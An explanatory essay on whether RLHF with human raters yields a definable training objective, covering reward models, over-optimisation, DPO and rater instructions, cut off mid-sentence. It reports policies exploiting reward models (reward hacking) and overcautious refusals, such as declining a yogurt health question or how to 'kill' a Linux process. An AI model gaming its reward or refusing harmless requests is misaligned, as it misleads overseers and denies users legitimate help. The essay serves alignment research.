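# Whether a feedback process containing human raters can count as a training specification

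## What would a training process need in order to have a specification?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Engineers use it when they cannot write a formula for good behaviour. For example, most people can pick the better of two condolence letters, but nobody has a program that measures whether such a letter has the right tone. Researchers first used the method on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes imitating example answers and practising on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

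Writers on AI safety usually assume that a training process has an objective, or training specification, which is a rule that determines how well any model does and that training pushes the model to satisfy. The rule is easy to identify when a programmer has written the score in code, but when the score comes from people, it is hard to say what would count as the rule. Until the rule is identified, outer alignment and inner alignment, two of the field's most common terms, have no clear meaning.

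### From ratings to a trained model

The usual example is InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. This report calls such workers raters, though they are also called labellers or annotators. The raters first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, which had previously only learned to continue text, to imitate those answers.

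Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking contained between 6 and 36 verdicts of the form "output A is better than output B". The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its numbers predict the raters' verdicts as well as possible.

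A formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952 links the numbers to the verdicts. In the form that *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives, with the prompt left out for brevity, it reads:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula also converts a preference rate into a score gap. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. A gap twice as large would correspond to a preference rate of about 88%.

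This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any predicted verdict. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The policy (the model in training, seen as a rule from inputs to outputs) writes answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is

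average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt and y the policy's answer. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The engineers choose β, the price of moving. They include the penalty because a policy that chases the reward model's score without restraint can end up with answers that score well and read badly, a problem known as over-optimisation.

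The penalty prevents accidents, but it also determines how strongly training shifts the model toward the answer raters prefer. Under this objective, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(reward gap/β). With the gap of 0.99 and β set to 1, the odds go up by a factor of 2.7, which matches the raters' 73 to 27 preference. With β at 0.1, they go up by a factor of roughly 20,000. So the same mild preference can become a mild tendency or a near certainty, depending on β, which raters never see.

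No human judges anything during this last step. Raters return only if the team repeats the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model and training a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can do this indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from the earlier models that had only imitated example answers. In any later round, the raters judge a system that their earlier verdicts helped to shape.

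### What outer and inner alignment compare

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which starts from the fact that engineers specify an objective function and let training find a model's parameters, rather than programming each one. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, explained the two problems this creates in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function (an objective function with its sign reversed, so that lower is better) to what people want the system to do. Inner alignment concerns the possible difference between that loss function and what the trained model has learned to pursue.

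Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes outer alignment as the question of whether we would like the model if training produced one that was trying to optimise the given loss or reward. Inner alignment is the question of how the training procedure can guarantee such a model. A standard example is a system trained to produce as many paperclips as possible, which *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* classes as a failure of outer alignment because no amount of further data would make paperclip production a good goal.

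Outer alignment compares the training objective with the designers' wishes, and inner alignment compares the trained model with that objective. Without an objective, neither comparison can be made. This is easy to miss because anyone who says "the objective we trained it on" has already assumed that there is one.

Hubinger's notion of a loss that is "outer aligned at optimum" puts the assumption into symbols. Write X for all possible inputs and A for all possible outputs. A model is then a function from X to A, and a loss L takes a whole such function and returns one real number:

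L : (X → A) → ℝ

The loss L is outer aligned at optimum if every model that minimizes L is at least trying to do what we want. This is a much weaker requirement than an exact match between the loss and human values. It constrains only the models that minimize L and leaves open how L ranks the others.

The form of L matters more here than the verdict on any particular loss. L takes the entire policy as input, including what the policy would do on inputs that never came up in training. The definition of outer alignment in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* has the same feature, since it covers all models that perform optimally "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". A footnote explains that perfect training means the best possible loss on every data point the model ever encounters, with no exception for those it encounters after training.

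Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind drew a similar picture in a September 2018 post on specification, robustness and assurance that opened the lab's safety research blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the launch to the alignment community. They distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind. The design specification is the objective they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes how the finished system behaves. Outer alignment then becomes agreement between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment becomes agreement between the design and revealed specifications. This matches Hubinger's terms only loosely, because he often means a goal represented inside the model, while the revealed specification describes behaviour.

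The word "specification" also has a looser sense, which causes some of the confusion. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. Human raters clearly take part in that task, since they are employed to tell a model what people want. But a design specification is the rule that remains when the task is finished. A parent can teach a child a great deal about good manners without there being a rule that scores every possible way of behaving at dinner. So one can grant that raters help to specify what a model should do and still doubt that the process contains a specification.

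### CoinRun, where the objective is code

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly in test levels, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end of the level.

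*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result with coins in the middle of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

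In all of these repairs, the researchers changed the levels and left the reward code as it was. Everyone involved could agree that the objective was right and that the agent had learned something else. In DeepMind's terms, the design specification matched the ideal specification, but the revealed specification matched neither.

On every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the training record distinguishes them. The reward function does distinguish them, because it is code that anyone can run on a level with the coin in the middle. There it returns 10 at the coin and 0 at the wall, even though no agent met such a level in the original training. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give relies on this. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it acts in a goal-directed way in the new environment but gets low reward there,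 so the definition applies only if there is a fact about what the reward is in that environment.

In CoinRun, any room for argument is about the agent's behaviour. An agent that heads right might be seeking the end of the level, or it might be seeking a tall wall that faces left. The researchers ran further experiments to separate these and favoured "move right". They had to infer the revealed specification from this evidence, but the design specification needed no such investigation. One team gives a reward of 10 for the coin and another gives 1, but nobody treats these as two objectives, because the same policies are best under both.

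A person who watches recordings of the game and approves the good runs could replace the line of code. In training, every successful run ends at both the coin and the wall, and the rater approves them all. If someone later moves the coin and the agent runs past it, the existing approvals are consistent with both the view that the agent failed at its objective and the view that it carried it out. Deciding between them requires a counterfactual verdict, the one the rater would have given on a run they never saw. Most people would be happy to guess that verdict in a game about a coin, but the guess is less safe with harder material. Alignment researchers have disagreed over an example about AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program) largely for this reason.

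### Five tests

The definitions and the CoinRun case together say a good deal about what a training specification has to be like. The list that follows is this reference's reading of what the definitions assume, and nobody quoted above sets it out in this form. A rule is a training specification if it meets five conditions:

1. It drives training.
2. It gives one score per behaviour.
3. It covers behaviour never rated.
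4. It stays fixed.
5. What it scores does not alter it.

The requirement that the rule drive training comes from the idea of a design specification as the objective that designers actually use, and from Hubinger's phrase for the objective, the one "we trained it on". A mission statement on the company's website may describe the designers' wishes perfectly, but if it doesn't change any parameters, it belongs with the ideal specification. A rule can drive training indirectly, through a stand-in, but it must causally affect the updates.

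A specification must give each behaviour one score, the single real number on the right-hand side of Hubinger's arrow. If a rule gave the same policy a high score and a low score at once, "the lowest possible loss" would be undefined. The zero point and the units can be chosen freely, as with the coin worth 10 or 1. The scoring can also involve chance. If a rater approves a certain answer seven times in ten, the long-run average is still one number, provided that there is a fact about how the rater would respond in the long run.

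A specification must cover behaviour that was never rated, because it takes the whole policy as its input. This coverage allowed researchers to say that the CoinRun agent had gone wrong. Without it, "the model failed to generalise to the objective" loses its meaning in the situations where people most want to say it, since a failure to generalise is by definition a failure off the training data. This test is probably the hardest for anything built out of human judgements to meet, because people have only made a finite number of them.

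The case for requiring a fixed rule is weaker, though still good. Outer alignment at optimum is defined for a single loss, L, and its minimum. If the rule in March and the rule in June rank policies differently, a policy that is optimal in March may be mediocre in June, and the claim that the loss is aligned at its optimum is incomplete unless we specify which version we mean. Lambert points out that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a static part of the environment, which the agent's designer cannot change. RLHF replaces it with a learned model, which gives the designer much more control. One could date each version of a changing rule and call it a specification in its own right. That seems fine when changes are few and somebody records them, as when a team fits a new reward model for each round. It is much less convincing when the rule drifts from hour to hour and no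 one notices.

The last condition, that a policy must not be able to change the rule that scores it, is the easiest to dispute. Suppose a policy can change the rule, for instance by changing the raters' tastes. We can still give each policy the score it gets after it has affected the raters, and the result is again a function from policies to numbers, so the notation alone doesn't require the condition. The condition is needed because people want the objective to be a standard that exists before the model does, so that they can ask whether the standard is good and then whether the model meets it. If the model can change the standard, a high score may mean that it did well or that it changed the standard, and the rule alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Someone who doesn't need a standard of this kind can drop the condition and work with the other four.

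CoinRun's line of code meets all five requirements. It produces the rewards in training, returns one number for each run, and works on any level. Nobody edits it during training, and nothing an agent does inside the game can alter it. Most rewards that programmers write for closed simulated worlds will also meet the requirements easily, which may be why researchers could use the word "objective" for so long without saying what counts as one.

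### Three candidates

In a feedback process with human raters there are three plausible places to look for the rule, and InstructGPT contains all of them.

The reward model is the obvious candidate for the specification, since it produces the numbers that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) treat it this way in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out the approach as a research programme. A user gives feedback, a reward model learns from the feedback, and an agent optimises the learned reward. "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for", they write. They hold that some human intentions may be impossible to state precisely in formal terms, and that training may therefore have to involve "learning a specification". On their account, then, a process that begins with human judgement ends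 with a design specification, but only once the reward model has learned from the feedback.

The rating instructions have a different claim to being the specification, because they are the only part of the process where the designers write down what they want, as an ordinary engineering specification does. A rater at OpenAI who was unsure how to weigh a truthful answer against a friendlier one would naturally consult them. But Ouyang and colleagues also told their raters to use their best judgement, so the instructions did not fully determine the ratings.

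That leaves the raters' verdicts. The reward model exists to predict them, and the usual description of it suggests that they, or something behind them, are the real target. Lambert calls the reward model "the optimization target for RLHF" in one chapter, but says in another that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", which implies a further objective that it stands in for. Ouyang and colleagues offer one candidate when they say that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers. But "the verdicts" can mean either the judgements that about 40 contractors actually made, which are a finite list in a data file, or the judgements those contractors would have made on any output at all, which nobody has recorded.

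## Is the learned reward model the objective?

The reward model seems to meet the five tests best. It supplies the scores used to train the policy in the reinforcement learning stage, in which no rater takes part. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the learned reward model as the optimisation target, so that the system maximises a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and engineers freeze its parameters during a run, so nothing the policy writes can change how answers are scored.

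The learned reward model also scores behaviour that nobody rated, a useful property that CoinRun's reward code shared. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use a method called exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" No rater has compared tens of thousands of one-word answers to that question, but the reward model ranks them all.

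The claim that the algorithm receives the reward model's score needs a small correction, though. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard practice, engineers fold the penalty for moving away from the starting model into the reward for each answer:

r(x, y) − β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The part in brackets depends on the policy, so its value for a given answer falls as the policy becomes more likely to give that answer.

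A supporter of the reward model can reply that the objective is the whole expression, including the penalty, and that this expression still assigns one number to each policy. That seems right but incomplete. The penalty measures distance from whatever model training started with, and nobody values closeness to that model for its own sake. Engineers include the penalty largely because they do not want the policy that scores highest on the reward model. Avoiding that policy would be strange if the reward model were the objective, but experiments give engineers reason to avoid it.

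### Over-optimisation

If a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score almost always rises. People's approval also rises, but only for a while, and then it often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines over-optimisation in roughly these words.

Measuring the effect with real people is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against a proxy and measured how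 the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gold score then followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

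with different constants for each method. Early on, when d is small, the first term dominates and the gold score climbs. For best-of-n it peaks at d = a/2b. By d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then checked that it held for n up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction and not only a curve drawn through known points. Bigger proxies and more labels improved the results. In their setup the KL penalty did not buy a better gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

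The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment shows one network diverging from another, and *The Veto Variable* rightly notes that this caveat applies to any conclusion about deployed systems. The usual defence is that the gold model is much larger than the proxy, just as human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Real raters are also less consistent than a gold model, which gives the same answer every time, so there is little reason to expect the problem to be milder with people.

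An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample: a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer and does no harm, because it ranks the answers correctly. Random error is fairly benign too. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold gain is then the proxy's gain multiplied by

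Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, only half of the apparent improvement is real, but the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. The gold score can fall only if the errors are worse than this, for example if they cluster in the kinds of answer that optimisation selects.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a good example of such an error. When training weighted harmlessness heavily, policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model not used in training gave them low ones. On another dataset, where the prompts really were harmful, the scores no longer conflicted because refusing was correct. The error resembles the one in CoinRun, with refusal in place of the wall and harmlessness in place of the coin, but here it is in the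 reward. If the reward model is the objective, the policies that refused the yogurt question learned their objective correctly.

A separate question is how much optimisation the verdicts can support at all. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own independent quality, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers and carries no information about the quality of any other. The most anyone can do with the data is to pick the best of the answers it mentions, and the best of many draws from a bell curve lies only slightly further out than the best of a few. This leads to a ceiling on the true gain:

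gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the policy's allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Ignoring p, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the data's part of the ceiling by only about 40%. If K grows much beyond log(pM), the extra divergence can't improve the policy and may let it exploit the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the broader finding that returns diminish very fast. They have not yet run the test with human verdicts.

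This makes the reward model do less well on the coverage test. It returns a number for every answer, but for answers very different from those the raters compared, the number reflects how the network extrapolates more than what any rater thought. If that number were still the objective, "over-optimisation" would be the wrong word, because a policy can't pursue its own objective too well. People who use the word are judging the policy by another standard, which in these experiments is the gold model, standing in for the raters.

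### Departures from the raters' verdicts

A reward model can also disagree with raters before any policy has trained against it. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models usually reach at most 60–75% accuracy on verdicts held out from training, where guessing would give 50%. They treat this as part of a wider problem they call objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its environment and then uses the predictions to act. The most accurate predictor in that setting may not be the most useful one.

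In RLHF, the mismatch is between three activities that engineers tend to think of as one: fitting the reward model to agree with raters' verdicts, training the policy to raise the reward model's score, and evaluating the finished system with benchmarks or new human ratings. No equation links the three. Engineers commonly assume that the model improves as long as the reward rises, but Lambert and Calandra point out that nobody has shown this. One of their examples is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. In their view, a reward model is good if its scores track later evaluations, even if another would be easier to train against. By that standard, the reward model is a tool that engineers judge by its results.

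*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a reward model agrees with the human choices it was trained on. The study used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which a human had chosen one of each pair as more helpful or less harmful. It compared two open-source OpenAssistant reward models, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. Training raised agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%. On the remaining 26% of pairs, the trained model scored the rejected dialogue higher.

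The 26% figure is easy to misread. The paper's abstract ties it to the parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the humans, but in the body of the paper it is a share of all the pairs. It combines pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training with pairs that training made worse:

| Reward model's match with the human choice | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
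|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |

The 26% in the first row is a coincidence, since those are the pairs on which training succeeded. The last column comes from a separate check in which GPT-4 Turbo labelled each dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness. The column seems to count only pairs where those labels favoured one side, and on 73% of pairs they favoured neither. Where the reward model stayed wrong, GPT-4 Turbo's labels usually agreed with the reward model rather than the human.

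So the 26% should not all be counted as the reward model's failures. Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand, often could not tell the two dialogues apart, and concluded that noise in the dataset is partly responsible. A reward model that reproduced every verdict would have memorised the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. But some of the errors look like the model's own. When the researchers had another language model reword a sample of the dialogues while keeping the meaning, agreement with the human choices dropped by three points, partly because of changes in how positive the text sounded.

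How many of the 26% of pairs are errors depends on what the objective is. If it is the list of recorded verdicts, all of them are errors. If it is something more stable that the verdicts reflect, such as what the same raters would say after careful reflection, some of the pairs are corrections. If it is the reward model, its scores are right by definition and none of the pairs is an error, a conclusion few readers of the study will want to accept.

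### Different reward models from the same verdicts

A team could delete its reward model and fit another to the same verdicts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fitted 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, then turned each one into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed.

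The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out verdicts. The largest ones averaged 69.2% accuracy on a dialogue task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task. The disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them. The verdicts therefore determine the reward model's behaviour fairly well on answers like those the raters saw, but much less well on the answers that training later produces.

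Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also found a wide spread among ten reward models they trained on one dataset with identical settings. The models gave very different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Differences in raw scores can be harmless, since the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary. The best-of-16 result is stronger evidence, because moving the zero point can't change which of 16 answers comes first.

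A reward model's preferences also depend on its base model, the language model that a team converts into the reward model. Christian and colleagues describe an earlier finding about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. The difference appeared again when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and it faded surprisingly slowly as they added training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) adds that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

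There is, however, some evidence of stability. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that across five seeds, the standard deviation of scores on a standard reward-model benchmark was only about 0.011 overall, but 0.072 on the part that depends on subtle differences between answers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about which answer is best.

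If the reward model is the objective, then the objective depends partly on the random seed. Two teams with the same raters, instructions, verdicts and code, but with different seeds, would be training towards different objectives without knowing it. This view is coherent, since a programmer could also pick a reward function at random, but engineers don't think of reward models this way. They commonly average several of them to reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helps but does not eliminate the problem, because the models share some of their mistakes. Averaging makes sense if the reward models are estimates of one quantity, but it would be odd if they were unrelated objectives.

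### Replacing the reward model partway

The reward model meets the requirement of staying fixed only within a single training run. Many developers repeat the whole cycle, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes newer workflows in which developers fit reward models repeatedly rather than once near the start.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how repeated rounds of RLHF affect overoptimisation. They kept the gold-and-proxy design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then fitted a new proxy, from the same starting checkpoint each round, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly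 every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, so the policy had lost everything it had gained. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at that distance. Fitting each new reward model to all the verdicts collected so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. They note in an appendix that nothing guarantees quick convergence to a performatively stable reward model, one that retraining would leave unchanged.

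In the most reliable version of the experiment, the objective of the round-four policy is fairly easy to identify. Each round restarted policy training from the original model, so only the fourth reward model trained that policy directly. The first three affected it only by influencing which answers the gold model labeled. One could therefore date the fourth reward model and call it the specification.

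In another version, each round continued training the policy from the previous round. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The final policy still showed the effects of reward models that had already been replaced. Calling the latest reward model the objective leaves out much of what training did to this policy, and calling all four the objective gives a list of rules that rank answers differently. It is more natural to say that the team was aiming at the gold model throughout and tried four times to approximate it.

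### Direct preference optimisation

Some training processes have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on raters' verdicts, with no reinforcement learning stage.

It starts from the usual objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence. For any reward r, the best possible policy is known exactly:

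π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The formula that links scores to verdicts uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. This leaves

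P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β × log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β × log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

where σ is now the function that turns a number into a probability. Every quantity on the right can be computed from the policy and the starting model. Engineers can therefore adjust the policy until this formula predicts the raters' verdicts as well as possible, just as they would otherwise adjust a reward model. The log-ratio β × log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

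Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write answer A and half as likely to write answer B. The implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 53%. For that chance to reach 73%, the policy must raise the odds of A over B by a factor of about 20,000 relative to the starting model. The two-stage method gave the same factor with the same β because it and DPO have the same optimum.

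The implicit reward is a poor objective, however, because it changes with every update to the policy it scores. Worse, every policy is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward. If we put β × log(π/π_ref) into the first equation as the reward, we get π back. Since every policy satisfies this objective perfectly, we can't use it to judge whether training succeeded, and the question of inner alignment becomes trivial.

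The DPO loss is a better candidate. It is a fixed formula over a fixed file of verdicts, it drives training, and the policy can't alter it. But it depends only on the probabilities the policy gives the answers in that file. Two policies that match on those answers get the same loss, even if one is rude in reply to every prompt outside the file. So the DPO loss fails the coverage test, where the reward model was strong.

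DPO and the two-stage method have the same ideal optimum, so a defender might argue that the reward the two-stage method would have learned can serve as DPO's objective too. But finite training may not reach that optimum. *HAF-RM* (2024) tested DPO's implicit reward on comparisons from datasets not used in its training, and nearly all the accuracies were around 50%, no better than guessing. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same verdicts learned noticeably different features.

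DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still over-optimises. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that later work by Rafailov and others found the familiar pattern in DPO, with performance rising and then falling, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the problem as common to RLHF, DPO and best-of-n selection. Researchers still recognise the failure in DPO because they compare the policy with something outside the training loss.

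### What developers check the reward model against

Despite these objections, one can still defend the view that the reward model is the objective. If CoinRun's programmer had rewarded reaching the wall by mistake, noticed, and rewritten the code, we would say that the first objective was wrong, not that there had been none. Similarly, a defender can say that each reward model is the objective of the run that uses it, that over-optimisation is a failure of outer alignment, and that replacing a reward model corrects a bad specification. This account is consistent for a single run with a frozen reward model, and it is probably the best explanation of why a particular policy refuses to talk about yogurt.

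The comparison with a programming mistake fails because developers find the two faults differently. CoinRun's programmer would compare the code with what they had wanted, which was never part of the training process. Developers who use RLHF consult the raters again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard advice that a high reward-model score is not enough, and that a team should also test the finished system on held-out human judgements. Raters supplied the original verdicts, and in iterated training they also supply the next batch, so replacing the reward model is a planned part of the process.

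The reward model is the candidate closest in form to a loss function, but developers discard it when it departs too far from the raters' judgments. They would be unlikely to do that if it were the standard they were training towards. The raters' judgments, in turn, depend partly on the developers' written instructions about what to reward.

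## Are the rating instructions the objective?

Developers replace a reward model that drifts too far from its raters, which is evidence that the reward model is not the objective. Many of them also replace raters who drift too far from the instructions. By the same reasoning, this is evidence that the rating instructions are the objective, since these developers treat a rater's verdict as the mistake when it conflicts with the instructions.

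The instructions also do well on two of the five tests. A rule against insulting people applies to every answer a model could write, so the instructions seem to cover behaviour that nobody has rated. Nothing the policy writes can edit the instructions. They drive training only indirectly, through raters and a reward model, but the first test allows that.

### Choosing and correcting raters

In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI largely treated the rating instructions as the objective. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. Before hiring raters, they judged a set of prompts and answers themselves and compared each candidate's judgements with their own. They looked for at least 75% agreement both on which texts were sensitive and on which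 answers were better, but they used the figure as a guide and made the final choice subjectively. All 19 raters who later answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

Other teams correct raters after hiring them. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students first worked through a pilot set together and discussed each item of the scoring rubric until they all applied it the same way. If a student later preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the researchers sent the work back. *Omni-Reward* (2025) checked both the judgments and the written criteria, and discarded 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific.

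Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in an early project. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They picked raters for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers later compared a sample of the raters' choices with their own and found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. They had told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only honest answers, but raters often preferred answers with broken web links, a kind of falsehood that is very easy to check.

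Nobody could tell from that project's instructions what it was training for, and the approach is still in use. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told 3,603 raters in five countries to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that teams often leave the criteria unstated on purpose, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to learn them from the verdicts. So whether the instructions could be the objective depends on what the designers hired the raters to do.

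### Coyne's three roles for raters

Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three things that raters might be doing, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

If raters are an extension of the designers, they judge the cases that the designers don't have time to judge. They should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees with a verdict may overrule it.

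When ratings are treated as evidence, raters can tell the designers something they do not already know, so an unexpected verdict gives the designers reason to change their minds. A verdict may be evidence about a plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive.

If raters have authority, their verdict counts because of who gave it. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a question even if there is no correct answer to discover. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group might gain it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agreed to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that the raters answer to the developers, who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let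 those agencies supervise the government.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

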